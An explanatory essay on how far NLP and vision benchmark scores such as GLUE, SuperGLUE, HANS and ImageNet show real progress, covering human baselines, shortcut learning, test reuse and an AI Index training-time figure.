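Synced's news report *Microsoft MT-DNN Surpasses Human Baselines on GLUE Benchmark Score* put the model's gain on WNLI at 20 points over most earlier methods. Its gain over earlier versions of MT-DNN, which scored 65.1, was 23.9 points. WNLI makes up one ninth of the GLUE score, so that gain added 2.7 points, about five times the margin by which MT-DNN beat the human baseline. With its old WNLI score, MT-DNN would have scored 84.9 on GLUE, well below the human baseline.

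The gain amounts to 35 more correct answers on a test of 146 items, and eight of them came from a majority vote. *A Hybrid Neural Network Model for Commonsense Reasoning* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes the method and reports that a single model scored 83.6 on WNLI. To do better on the leaderboard, the researchers saved the model's predictions at several points during training and took a majority vote of the last six sets, which scored 89.0. Those 5.4 points are worth 0.6 on the GLUE score. Without the vote, Microsoft's entry would have finished at about 87.0, just below the human baseline.

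The human score is too imprecise to show whether MT-DNN surpassed human performance. It is based on a sample of 500 items per task, which gives the human average a standard error of roughly half a point, as large as MT-DNN's lead. Using the linguistics students' score on CoLA would also have produced a tie. The crossing is better dated to the summer of 2019, when XLNet and RoBERTa reached 88.4 and 88.5, than to a particular day in June.

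#### How WNLI was built and how the gain was made

GLUE's creators made the WNLI items by copying the part of a Winograd puzzle that contains the pronoun and replacing the pronoun with one of the nouns it could refer to.

Wang and colleagues explain that many sentences in the small dataset's training set reappear in the development set with a different noun and the opposite label. A system that memorises the 634 training examples can therefore score far below chance on the development set. Several developers suspected that the task was broken, but the panel's score of 95.9 showed that people could solve it.

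The breakthrough came from Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues (2019), in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*. They turned each item back into a pronoun puzzle, hid the pronoun, and had BERT estimate how likely each noun was to fill the gap. This is close to what BERT does in pre-training, so the network needed little new skill. They then fine-tuned it to minimise

*loss = −log P(c₁) + α × max(0, log P(c₂) − log P(c₁) + β)*

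where *c₁* is the right noun and *c₂* the wrong one. The first term rewards the network for giving the right noun a high probability. The second penalises it unless the right noun beats the wrong one by a margin β, and α sets the size of the penalty.

For training data, the researchers ignored WNLI's own examples and used 1,322 similar but easier puzzles from an older dataset. They also generated 2.4 million rough imitations by finding Wikipedia sentences that use a noun twice and hiding the second use. Of the 200 imitations they checked by hand, 45% were hard, about as many were easy, and 8.5% had no clear answer.

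Without this extra training, BERT scored 65.8% on WNLI in the new format, one item better than the 65.1% baseline of always giving the more common answer. Training on the older puzzles raised its score to 71.9%, and training on both the Wikipedia sentences and the puzzles raised it to 74.7%. Kocijan and colleagues believed their model was the first to beat the baseline.

Pengcheng He and colleagues at Microsoft built on this approach. Their model scores how well each noun fits the gap and how similar the noun's internal representation is to the pronoun's, then averages the two scores. They also trained on the older puzzles. Their worked example merges three WNLI items about the same sentence into one question with three possible answers. As with QNLI, comparing the candidates is easier than judging each one separately.

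The new scores show progress on pronouns, but the skill was still fragile. When Kocijan and colleagues swapped the two parties in sentences from the original Winograd puzzles, their best model changed its answer correctly in only 55% of cases. Other developers quickly improved on these results, and *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that several systems had exceeded 90% on such puzzles by the end of 2019.

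### SuperGLUE as a harder replacement

GLUE's creators had begun work on a successor, SuperGLUE, before a system passed the human baseline in June. Wang and colleagues asked other researchers to propose tasks that most college-educated English speakers could solve but current systems could not. They received about 30 proposals and tested people and BERT on those that met their other criteria. They dropped tasks that were too hard for people without long training or too easy for BERT. Eight tasks remained, including RTE and a new version of the Winograd puzzles, called WSC. WSC's training and test sets share no sentences, and the rules forbid systems from sharing information between test items.

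The designers chose tasks on which people did better than machines, so part of the initial gap between the two reflects that choice. One task they left out, PAWS, involves judging whether two sentences with much the same words mean the same thing. BERT scored 91.9% on it and people scored 84%. On another omitted task, recognising insincere questions on Quora, BERT was ahead by half a point. A benchmark that included such tasks would have shown a much smaller gap in 2019.

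Wang and colleagues measured human performance themselves on four of the eight tasks, using a method similar to Nangia and Bowman's but somewhat stricter. Workers could practise on up to 30 examples, and only those who scored at or above the median went on to the test. They earned about $23.75 an hour and labelled 100 items per task, or the whole test set for WSC. Wang and colleagues reused Nangia and Bowman's result for RTE and took figures for the other three tasks from the papers that introduced the datasets. The average human score across the eight tasks was 89.8.

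The table shows this baseline next to the scores for Wang and colleagues' best version of BERT and the DeBERTa scores that Shavrina and Malykh copied from the leaderboard in May 2021.

| Task | What the system has to decide | People | BERT, 2019 | DeBERTa, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Is the answer to a question about a passage yes or no? | 89.0 | 79.0 | 90.4 |
| CB | Does a text show that its writer believes a claim? | 97.35 | 87.55 | 96.65 |
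| COPA | Which of two events is the likelier cause or effect? | 100 | 73.8 | 98.4 |
| MultiRC | Which of several answers about a paragraph are right? | 66.85 | 47.05 | 75.95 |
| ReCoRD | Which name from a news article fills a gap? | 91.5 | 71.65 | 94.3 |
| RTE | Does one text entail another? | 93.6 | 79.0 | 93.2 |
| WiC | Does a word have the same meaning in two sentences? | 80.0 | 69.5 | 77.5 |
| WSC | Does a pronoun refer to a given noun? | 100 | 64.3 | 95.9 |
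| SuperGLUE score | | 89.8 | 71.5 | 90.3 |

Wang and colleagues expected the 18-point gap to be hard to close, but models closed it in less than two years. T5 came within about a point of the human score, and Synced's *Microsoft DeBERTa Tops Human Performance on SuperGLUE NLU Benchmark* (2021) reported that DeBERTa passed it with 89.9 in the first week of January 2021. DeBERTa was also much smaller than T5, with 1.5 billion weights compared with 11 billion.

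As with GLUE, one task decided the result. By May, DeBERTa's lead had grown to half a point, but it was ahead of people on only three of the eight tasks. Its nine-point lead on MultiRC added 1.1 points to its average, twice its overall lead. Without MultiRC, people would have led 93.1 to 92.3.

The human score on MultiRC is also open to doubt. It comes from a majority vote of four native speakers, whose pay is unknown. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) also found inconsistent labels in the data. For a question about what changes an object's motion, the answer key counts "Mass of the object" as correct and "The object's mass" as wrong, so a careful reader would get one of them wrong.

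### What a crossing supports

The two crossings show only that, on a particular set of test items, a system trained on each task matched the official labels more often, on average, than small groups of briefly trained people. This was still a substantial achievement, and even a generous correction to the human score would only have delayed it. For example, if the linguistics students' result is closer to what people can do on CoLA, T5 still leads on GLUE by about two points.

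Passing the human baseline did not mean that the systems were better than people on every task, let alone than experts. T5 scored 53.1 on GLUE's separate diagnostic set, where experts in the field had scored 80.

A system's score relative to people on such a benchmark also doesn't show how capable it is more generally. Declerck and colleagues cite tests from early 2023 in which OpenAI's ChatGPT, without any training on the tasks, scored 58.0 on COPA, where guessing gets 50 and people had scored 100. It also scored below people on BoolQ, RTE and WiC. ChatGPT could write, translate and hold a conversation, none of which DeBERTa was built to do, yet DeBERTa was far ahead on SuperGLUE. Passing the human baseline in 2021 depended on fine-tuning for the test.

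Some researchers dispute that models passed the human baselines at all. Shavrina and Malykh argue that the plain average is the wrong way to combine task scores. They recalculated the rankings with the geometric and harmonic means, which penalise low scores more heavily, and people came first on both GLUE and SuperGLUE. On SuperGLUE, however, people came first because Shavrina and Malykh also included the two diagnostic sets, on which people do much better than DeBERTa, and not because of the new formula. With only the eight tasks that count towards the score, DeBERTa stays ahead whichever of the three averages is used.

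### The case for testing people, and how to do it better

A GLUE score is hard to interpret without a human baseline. A score of 80 could be excellent or poor, depending on how difficult and how well labelled the items are. A score of 100 is a bad substitute for the baseline, because some labels are wrong and some questions have no clear answer. Testing people also helps designers find faults. On WNLI it showed that the systems were failing on a sound task, and on QQP it showed that the labels did not match any instructions a worker could follow.

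Declerck and colleagues see value in comparing systems with people but argue that SuperGLUE's comparison is unfair to people. Their most prominent complaint is that systems answered the whole test set, while people answered only a small part of it, as little as 3% for BoolQ. This is a smaller problem than it sounds, because a random sample favours neither side, but it does make the human scores imprecise. With 100 items, a score of 89% has a standard error of about three points, twice DeBERTa's lead on BoolQ.

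Differences in how researchers tested people matter more, because they can bias the human score. On WiC, the score of 80 is the average of individual workers' scores, while most other tasks use a majority vote, which usually gives a higher result. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD, one of the three tasks where DeBERTa beats the human score, to $23.75 on the tasks where SuperGLUE collected its own human scores. Badly paid workers may have been less careful.

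Wrong labels also lower human scores. One BoolQ item asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The passage explains that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer is yes. A trained system can sometimes match such labels by exploiting patterns in the data that have nothing to do with the question. Declerck and colleagues conclude that these results provide no real evidence of superhuman language ability. They add that, without fairer tests, nobody can claim that people are still better either.

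They recommend that researchers train and pay people properly, report who took the test and how, and publish each person's answers. Others could then calculate the best and worst participants' scores and see whether a system had passed an average person, the best one or a panel, which they cannot tell from a single figure such as 87.1.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a more recent standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks for much the same information. Developers should state the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They should also describe the test conditions and any important differences between the human and AI tests. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why and offer another point of comparison. Nangia and Bowman's study meets many of these requirements, since it gives the instructions, the pay and the voting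 rule, but it does not state how many workers took part in total.

AI developers do not yet follow the standard consistently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on leading AI models from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable differences. The paper recommends that developers publish example test items and describe in detail how they got the models to perform at their best.

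## Whether higher scores mean better language understanding

By 2021 several systems had scored higher on GLUE and SuperGLUE than the people researchers had tested. Anyone who concludes that the systems had become better at understanding language assumes that they gained their points by understanding it. Specialists in testing treat this as a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. Even a test that gives the same score every time can lack it. For machine learning, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, describe construct validity as how well a dataset and its scoring rule represent the task researchers make claims about.

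No simple procedure can establish that a benchmark is valid. Researchers look for shortcuts that could give a system the right answers for the wrong reasons, then write test items on which those shortcuts fail.

### A shortcut in sentence pairs

A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answer to most test items without the ability that the test is meant to measure. Researchers have studied shortcuts most closely in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Four of GLUE's nine tasks take this form. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, give this example:

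"The judge was paid by the actor." → "The actor paid the judge."

The second sentence follows from the first. A system can find this out by working out who paid whom. It can also notice that every word of the second sentence appears in the first, and answer "yes" for that reason. Now exchange the two people in the first sentence:

"The actor was paid by the judge." → "The actor paid the judge."

Every word of the second sentence still appears in the first, but the second no longer follows from it. A system that relies on word overlap gets the first pair right and the second pair wrong. If nearly all test items resemble the first pair, we can't tell from the score which method the system uses. Developers usually draw training and test items from the same source, so a shortcut that works in training normally works on the test too.

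### Guessing the label from half of the question

Crowd workers wrote some of the sentences in MNLI, the largest inference task in GLUE, and in SNLI, an older dataset. Each worker received a sentence and wrote three new ones: one that was definitely true given the first, one that might be true, and one that was definitely not true. Researchers call each new sentence a hypothesis.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple program to predict the label from the hypothesis alone, using only which words and pairs of neighbouring words occurred in it. The task as defined can't be done without the first sentence, so the program should have done no better than always giving the most common label. It got 67.0% right on SNLI, where always giving the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On the part of MNLI's test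 set that covers the same genres as the training data, it got 53.9% right, compared with 35.4% for the most common label.

The program succeeded because the workers had habits in how they wrote each kind of sentence. For a false sentence, they often used a negation such as "never" or "nothing". For a sentence that might be true, they added a purpose or a reason, as in "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family". For a true sentence, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". The instructions for SNLI may have encouraged this, because their example of a true sentence was about animals outdoors. Cats appear often in SNLI's false sentences, probably because so many of the original photographs showed dogs.

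Other datasets have the same weakness. Adam Poliak and colleagues found in 2018 that hypothesis-only models did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten inference datasets, according to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019). *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well when language models, rather than crowd workers, write the sentences.

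Gururangan and colleagues tested how much full inference systems depended on such clues by dividing the test items into easy ones, which their program had labelled correctly, and hard ones, which it had mislabelled. The best of the three systems they tried scored 77.0% on MNLI overall, 87.6% on the easy items and 64.1% on the hard ones. They concluded that such systems rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis.

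Gururangan and colleagues showed that MNLI accuracy exaggerates a system's skill at inference, but we can't tell from their data by how much. A system that used only the clues in the second sentence would have failed on most of the hard items, because the program that relied on those clues got every one of them wrong. The system they tested got almost twice as many right as guessing among three labels would, so it must have used the first sentence too. Some easy items are also easy for good reasons, since if there is a dog, there is an animal.

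### BERT on the HANS test

The three systems in that experiment were older than BERT. McCoy and colleagues tested BERT with HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a set of 30,000 sentence pairs designed to reveal whether a system relies on word overlap. For each of three versions of this shortcut, they wrote five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They chose the vocabulary so that every sentence was plausible and general knowledge would not give the answer away. For example, a doctor and an actor could each plausibly pay the other.

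The table shows the results for the smaller version of BERT after training on MNLI. Guessing would score 50%.

| Shortcut: answer "yes" if the first sentence contains | Pair on which it misleads | BERT where "yes" is right | BERT where "yes" is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| all the words of the second | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 95% | 16% |
| the second as an unbroken string of words | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 99% | 4% |
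| the second as a complete grammatical unit | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 98% | 16% |

The same network scored 84% on MNLI, but it got every pair wrong when the sentences differed only by swapping subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

People found HANS harder than MNLI but did not make the same mistakes as BERT. Three linguists averaged 97% accuracy. Crowd workers averaged 76%, after McCoy and colleagues excluded more than half of them for failing simple control questions. The remaining workers were about equally accurate whether the right answer was "yes" (75%) or "no" (77%), whereas BERT answered "yes" to almost everything.

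MNLI contains few examples that would have trained BERT to do better than the shortcut. Among the training pairs in which the first sentence contains every word of the second, the shortcut gives the right answer for 2,158 and the wrong one for 261. About half of those 261 have a negation in the first sentence only, so a network could get that half right by learning another shortcut.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 pairs of the HANS type to the training data, an increase of about 8%, and retrained BERT. It scored 100% on every part of HANS, while its accuracy on MNLI rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. This is the strongest evidence in the study against reading an MNLI score as a measure of understanding, because the two versions of BERT scored almost the same on this GLUE task, but only the original treated "the doctor saw the lawyer" as implying "the lawyer saw the doctor".

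The retrained version had not learned grammar in general. When McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the extra training, BERT generalized to some new cases, such as getting every subject-object exchange right without training on any. But it also began answering "no" to all passive sentences of one type, including those it had previously judged correctly, probably because "no" was the answer for every passive in its extra training. On another team's sentences about comparisons, its accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

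HANS also leaves most of BERT's MNLI score unexplained. Only 2,419 of the 392,702 training pairs, or 0.6%, have complete word overlap. If the test set is similar, the strict form of the shortcut can affect well under one point of BERT's 84. The rest must come from looser versions of the shortcut, clues in the hypothesis or some grasp of the sentences, and HANS does not measure how much each contributes.

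A later experiment suggests that using the shortcut slightly raises a model's GLUE score, so a developer competing for the top of the leaderboard would have had a reason to keep it. *UNMASK* (2026) trained the smaller BERT in the ordinary way and measured 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% (with a spread of 9.8 points) on the misleading word-overlap pairs in HANS. Training designed to discount shortcuts raised accuracy on those pairs to 54.3%, though with a spread of almost 19 points, and lowered MNLI accuracy by about 0.9 points.

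### The case that the gains were real

Experiments like these led some researchers to dismiss the progress of language systems altogether. Bowman (2021) argues in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that many of them went too far. He had co-authored both the hypothesis-only study and GLUE's human baseline, so he knew the benchmarks' faults well. He uses "underclaiming" for statements that make current systems look considerably less capable than they are, often because the statements are based on the failures of older systems.

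His main example concerns SQuAD, a test in which a system answers questions about a passage. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added misleading sentences to the passages, which confused the best systems of the time but not people. Researchers kept citing this weakness as a fact about neural networks in general after pre-training had changed the results. The table shows F1 scores that Bowman collected for the ordinary test and for Jia and Liang's two altered versions.

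| System | Year | Ordinary SQuAD | First altered version | Second altered version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet (ensemble) | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

Between 2017 and 2019 the score rose by eight points on the ordinary test and by 30 and 27 on the altered ones. The first alteration lowered the score by 42 points in 2017 but by only 20 in 2019. If pre-training had only made systems better at exploiting shortcuts, that drop should have stayed about the same. BERT and XLNet also set records on GLUE, so at least part of what raised their GLUE scores helped on a test where superficial matching leads to wrong answers. Bowman also points to DeBERTa's near-perfect score on SuperGLUE's pronoun puzzles, on which BERT had done no better than guessing.

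Studies of language models' failures tend to examine older models. Bowman randomly sampled ten analyses of pre-trained networks from a 2021 conference. None covered a network released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT. Anyone who reads such papers alongside announcements of new records is comparing the failures of older models with the successes of newer ones. Bowman therefore proposes that researchers who report a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best current ones, and whether somebody designed the test to trick that model or a similar one.

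He especially criticises conclusions drawn from tests made up of a model's own mistakes. If a model makes any errors, a researcher can collect enough of them to build a test on which it scores zero. The same could be done to a careful person, because people reasonably disagree about some labels. Such a score therefore does not measure ability. HANS is less open to this objection, since McCoy and colleagues chose its templates in advance and the shortcut gives the right answer for half of the pairs. But they did aim it at a suspected weakness, and the network they tested was soon far behind the best available.

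Bowman considers hype a serious problem too, but he argues that underclaiming can lead companies to ignore researchers' warnings about bias or other harm. A company that can see that a system works for its purposes will not trust researchers who claim that the system understands nothing. He says underclaiming also makes it harder to prepare for more capable systems.

Part of the disagreement concerns the word "understanding". Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning, because meaning relates language to something outside language. Bowman accepts the argument under that definition, but observes that it can't be used to predict how well such a system will do on text-only tasks. Under the same definition, a translation program could have a detailed internal model of the world and still work without meaning. Higher GLUE scores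 are therefore consistent with Bender and Koller's argument, which does not show that the scores are inflated.

### How larger models do on tests for shortcuts

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested eight large language models on 3,000 pairs from MNLI and 3,000 from each part of HANS. The table shows results for some of these models when given only an instruction, without worked examples or a request to reason step by step. The HANS columns cover the pairs on which the shortcut misleads. The first row gives McCoy and colleagues' figures for BERT for comparison.

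| Model | MNLI | All words | Unbroken string | Grammatical unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on MNLI | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 54.3% | 42.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 57.7% | 40.7% | 53.8% | 34.9% |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2% | 97.7% | 48.6% | 47.2% |
| GPT-4 | 85.6% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 80.0% |

GPT-4 handled the misleading pairs far better than BERT. It did not do so by answering "no" more often, because it also got about 96% right where the answer was "yes". Yet its accuracy on MNLI was almost the same as BERT's, so this GLUE task alone would show almost no progress between the two. BERT had trained on hundreds of thousands of MNLI pairs and could learn the workers' habits, whereas GPT-4 received only an instruction. A benchmark that rewards shortcuts can therefore hide an improvement in understanding as well as exaggerate one.

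Yuan and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts. With three worked examples in the prompt, LLaMA2-Chat-70B answered "yes" to nearly everything and scored below 4% on all three kinds of misleading pair, much worse than the version with 7 billion weights. Without examples, the larger version did slightly better on all three. GPT-4 was the strongest model overall with or without examples.

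GPT-4 also struggled when Yuan and colleagues added an irrelevant phrase with a negation, such as "and green is not red", to the second sentence of the MNLI pairs. Its accuracy dropped from 85.6% to 54.3%. The added phrases are supposed to be always true, so that the right answer stays the same. But some, including "and history never change", are not logical truths, and a careful reader could fairly say that they do not follow from the first sentence. Part of the 31-point drop may therefore come from wrong labels. By Bowman's rule, these failures are also weak evidence about the systems of 2026, since OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times.

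Word overlap appears to have still mattered to a later model. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-72B on inference pairs that contain metaphors and found that accuracy tended to be higher on datasets where the two sentences were more similar. The paper suggests that overlap may explain the model's strong results on metaphor. However, the datasets with less overlap also tended to have longer sentences, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of overlap.

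#### Consistent answers

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue more optimistically in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that once a model has mastered a task, it gives the same answers however a user presents the questions. They tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. They asked each question in 24 versions, combining two prompt wordings, two numbers of worked examples, three levels of random noise in the text and two settings for output randomness. A model counted as consistent on a question only if all 24 answers agreed.

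Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency. On film reviews, where all nine models were 95% to 97% accurate, they were consistent on 81% to 94% of the questions. On a set of graduate-level science questions, where accuracy averaged 45%, consistency was much lower. However, two OpenAI models were within a point of each other in accuracy on BoolQ, a SuperGLUE task, but the larger was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%.

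The study addresses the common complaint that a high score may depend on one lucky wording of the prompt, but it does not test for shortcuts. The versions differ in their instructions, examples and noise, while the question keeps its meaning and its clues. A model that always answered "yes" when two sentences shared their words could give the same wrong answer 24 times and still count as perfectly consistent. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues limit their conclusions to light changes that preserve meaning.

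### The rebuilt ImageNet test

Image recognition offers a cleaner experiment, because researchers have tested the same networks on a new version of ImageNet. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built it for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They searched Flickr for photographs from about the same period as ImageNet's, gave crowd workers nearly the same instructions for selecting suitable ones, and kept ten for each of the 1,000 categories.

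Every network did worse on the new photographs, with most of the drops between 11 and 14 percentage points of top-1 accuracy. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. Measured by top-5 accuracy, the best network of 2018 fell from 96% to 90%, a loss that Recht and colleagues equate with about five years of progress. Yet the order of the networks hardly changed, and a straight line describes the relationship well:

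*new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2*

The slope is greater than one, so each point gained on the old test corresponded to slightly more than one on the new.

Recht and colleagues divide the drop into three parts: overfitting to the test, a difference between the two sets of images, and chance. Developers had chosen their networks partly by their results on the old images, so those results could be too good. This overfitting should have hurt later networks more, because developers had by then tuned their methods on the same images for years, but the later networks' scores dropped slightly less. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about one point at most. The new images must therefore have been somewhat harder.

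In a further experiment, the researchers recorded the share of workers who agreed that each photograph belonged to its category. The main test set, which was meant to match the original, had an average share of 73%, and accuracy on it was on average 11.8 points lower than on the original. On a second set, with an average share of 85%, accuracy was 3.2 points lower. A third set contained the photographs that workers had chosen most often, with an average share of 93%, and accuracy on it was 2.1 points higher. This fits the suspicion that Coleman and colleagues' Flickr photographs, which came from the top search results, were easy. Average accuracy varied by 14 points across these sets of correctly labelled photographs, about the same as the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks since AlexNet. Worker agreement doesn't fully explain the differences, because the original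 images had an average share of 71%, almost the same as the main new set.

### A reliable ranking and a reliable level

A benchmark's ranking is reliable if systems that score higher on it would also score higher on a new test of the same kind. Its scores are reliable if they would stay the same on the new test. ImageNet ranked systems reliably, but their scores changed on a new test.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this can happen. Suppose that each network has a single skill *s*, and that the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Under their assumptions,

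*accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))*

where Φ converts its argument into a share between 0 and 1 and always rises with it. Harder images mean a larger μ, which lowers every network's accuracy. But on any one test the network with the greater *s* still comes out ahead. The researchers present this as an illustration and not as the true explanation.

The illustration assumes that a single number can describe each network, and the HANS results show a case where it can't. McCoy and colleagues tested four systems, which ranked from best to worst on MNLI as BERT, ESIM, DA and SPINN. SPINN rose from last place to second when scores were averaged over the misleading pairs in HANS. It analyses the grammatical structure of a sentence, which helps with these pairs. A ranking can therefore stay much the same on new items of the same kind but change on items that require a different skill.

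It is therefore safer to use the rising curves to rank systems than to say how accurate any of them is. The networks that improved on ImageNet from year to year were better at recognising photographs of that sort, and the GLUE leaders were probably better at items like GLUE's. Claims such as "the system is 90% accurate" or "the system has passed people" depend on the level of the score. MT-DNN led the human baseline by half a point, and rebuilding a test can move a system's score by more than ten points. It may not move people's scores in the same way. Recht and colleagues also rebuilt CIFAR-10, a set of smaller images, and the new images that were hardest for the networks did not significantly affect people's accuracy.

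### Repeated use of a test and leaked questions

Recht and colleagues had expected more overfitting after so many years of work on the same images, and a rough calculation shows why. At 76% accuracy, a score on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images has a standard error of about 0.2 points from the random choice of images. If a team tried 100 equally good networks with unrelated errors, the best score would on average be about 2.5 standard errors, or half a point, too high. On WNLI's 146 test items, picking the best of 100 networks would add about nine points. The effect is smaller in practice because similar networks make similar mistakes.

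Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why the damage on ImageNet was slight. First, developers may in effect follow a rule that protects competitions, counting a new result only if it clearly beats the old record, so they rarely build on lucky differences. Second, the networks they try may be too similar for selecting among them to have much effect. The experiment cannot rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every network's accuracy equally. It also covers only image tests, not GLUE's nine tasks.

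Leaked test questions are a different problem from reused tests, because a network trained on the questions and their answers can memorise them, while a developer who reuses a test learns only a score from each attempt. Leaks were not a concern for the ImageNet networks in the experiment, which learned from a fixed set of training images, but they are for language models trained on large amounts of web text. The answers to five of GLUE's tasks were already public in some form. McCoy and colleagues published HANS on a public website in 2019, so GPT-4 may have been trained on it, which makes the model's results on the misleading pairs less certain.

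Researchers can look for leaks by changing the wording and seeing whether accuracy falls. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that models would do unusually well on the original wording of questions they had memorised, and report that few questions showed this pattern. The check is weak because they reworded the instructions for each dataset, not the individual questions. A model that had memorised a film review and its label could still recognise the review. New test items, like those Recht and colleagues collected, give stronger evidence if nobody publishes them before the models finish training.

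### Whether any set of tasks can measure general ability

Even a benchmark with no shortcuts or leaks would cover only some uses of language. Raji and colleagues argue that no finite dataset can measure a general ability such as "language understanding". They compare such benchmarks to a museum in a children's book that supposedly contains everything in the world, but actually holds an arbitrary collection and leaves everything else outside.

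Their first objection is that the designers did not derive the tasks from a theory of language understanding. For GLUE they chose existing datasets, and for SuperGLUE they selected from colleagues' proposals, partly by practical criteria such as licences. (Raji and colleagues say the GLUE designers also called for proposals.) The resulting tasks leave out much of language use. GLUE has two tasks about single sentences, three about similarity and four about inference, all in English, but no systematic test of pragmatics (what speakers mean beyond their literal words). It also mixes knowledge of English, which is fairly self-contained, with knowledge of the world, which has no limit.

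ImageNet has similar gaps. Raji and colleagues cite a 2017 count in which 45% of the images of known origin came from the United States, about 1% from China and 1.2% from India. The objects also tend to be in the middle of the picture, which is not how people usually encounter them.

Raji and colleagues' second objection is to how people use the scores. Once a benchmark is taken to measure a general ability, researchers compete on it for its own sake and companies use it in advertising. Microsoft called DeBERTa's SuperGLUE result "an important milestone toward general AI". Raji and colleagues do not think that adding tasks would make a benchmark general. They recommend benchmarks for specific, well-described tasks. For broader questions, they suggest methods such as systematic test suites like HANS, error analysis, and experiments that remove one part of a system at a time.

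Bowman agrees in a footnote that better benchmarks alone are unlikely to be enough, but he still wants them because they would give researchers better evidence of what systems can do. A broader reply is that every test samples only part of an ability. A driving test covers a few streets, and examiners rely on it because people who pass usually drive acceptably elsewhere. On this view, a benchmark can leave out much of an ability as long as it predicts performance on other tasks, which researchers can check.

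The results so far differ by type of system. Recht and colleagues cite a study by Simon Kornblith and others in which networks with higher ImageNet accuracy usually also did better on other image collections after being retrained on them. BERT and XLNet likewise improved on both GLUE and the altered SQuAD passages. But the prediction fails for DeBERTa and ChatGPT, because DeBERTa scored much higher on SuperGLUE but was less versatile.

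## Comparing gains made at different times

Even when a benchmark measures the right ability, two gains on it are comparable only if the test stayed the same throughout and a gain of a given size means as much late in the series as early on. A widely repeated figure from the AI Index shows how much can go wrong when the test changes.

### From three hours to 88 seconds

In 2019 the AI Index reported that the time needed to train an image classifier on cloud computers had fallen from about three hours in October 2017 to about 88 seconds in July 2019. ADTmag's *2019 AI Index Report Offers Comprehensive Look at State of AI Worldwide* (2019) put this first in its list of major findings. The 2017 and 2019 figures both have problems.

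The three-hour run is fast.ai's DAWNBench entry, which Stanford DAWN lists under April 2018, not October 2017. The organisers made the competition's first ImageNet entries themselves, and their DAWNBench analysis gives a training time of 10 days, 10 hours and 42 minutes. The AI Index's page on training costs describes another run from October 2017, which took over 13 days. Readers of the 2019 edition could therefore find two baseline training times for October 2017, one about 100 times as long as the other.

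The 88-second result comes from MLPerf and uses top-1 accuracy, whereas the series in the AI Index's graph comes from DAWNBench and uses top-5, according to a note under the graph. The graph omits the 88-second result, but the headline claim depends on it. The change of accuracy target probably matters little. MLPerf required 75.9% top-1 accuracy in that round, according to insideHPC's *Google Cloud and NVIDIA Set New Training Records on MLPerf v0.6 Benchmark* (2019). Google's half-hour DAWNBench entry, which met the 93% top-5 target, had a top-1 accuracy of 76.01%. The machines differed much more, since the fastest MLPerf entry ran on 1,024 of Google's TPU chips.

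Even the number 88 seems to be a mistake. *Scale MLPerf-0.6 models on Google TPU-v3 Pods* (Kumar, Bittorf and colleagues, 2019) gives the time of that entry as 76.9 seconds, and NVIDIA (2019) gives 80 seconds for its own. Since 76.9 seconds is 1.28 minutes, somebody probably misread the decimal as 1 minute 28 seconds, or 88 seconds. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) lists the same record as 1.3 minutes.

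The table shows how the speed-up depends on the choice of start and end. The last column gives the average time in which training time halved:

*halving time = months elapsed / log₂(speed-up)*

| Start | End | Speed-up | Months | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast.ai's run, with the AI Index's date (October 2017) | 88 seconds (MLPerf, July 2019) | 121 | 21 | 3.0 months |
| fast.ai's run, with DAWNBench's date (April 2018) | 76.9 seconds (MLPerf, July 2019) | 138 | 15 | 2.1 months |
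| fast.ai's run (April 2018) | 2 min 43 s (DAWNBench, May 2019) | 65 | 13 | 2.2 months |
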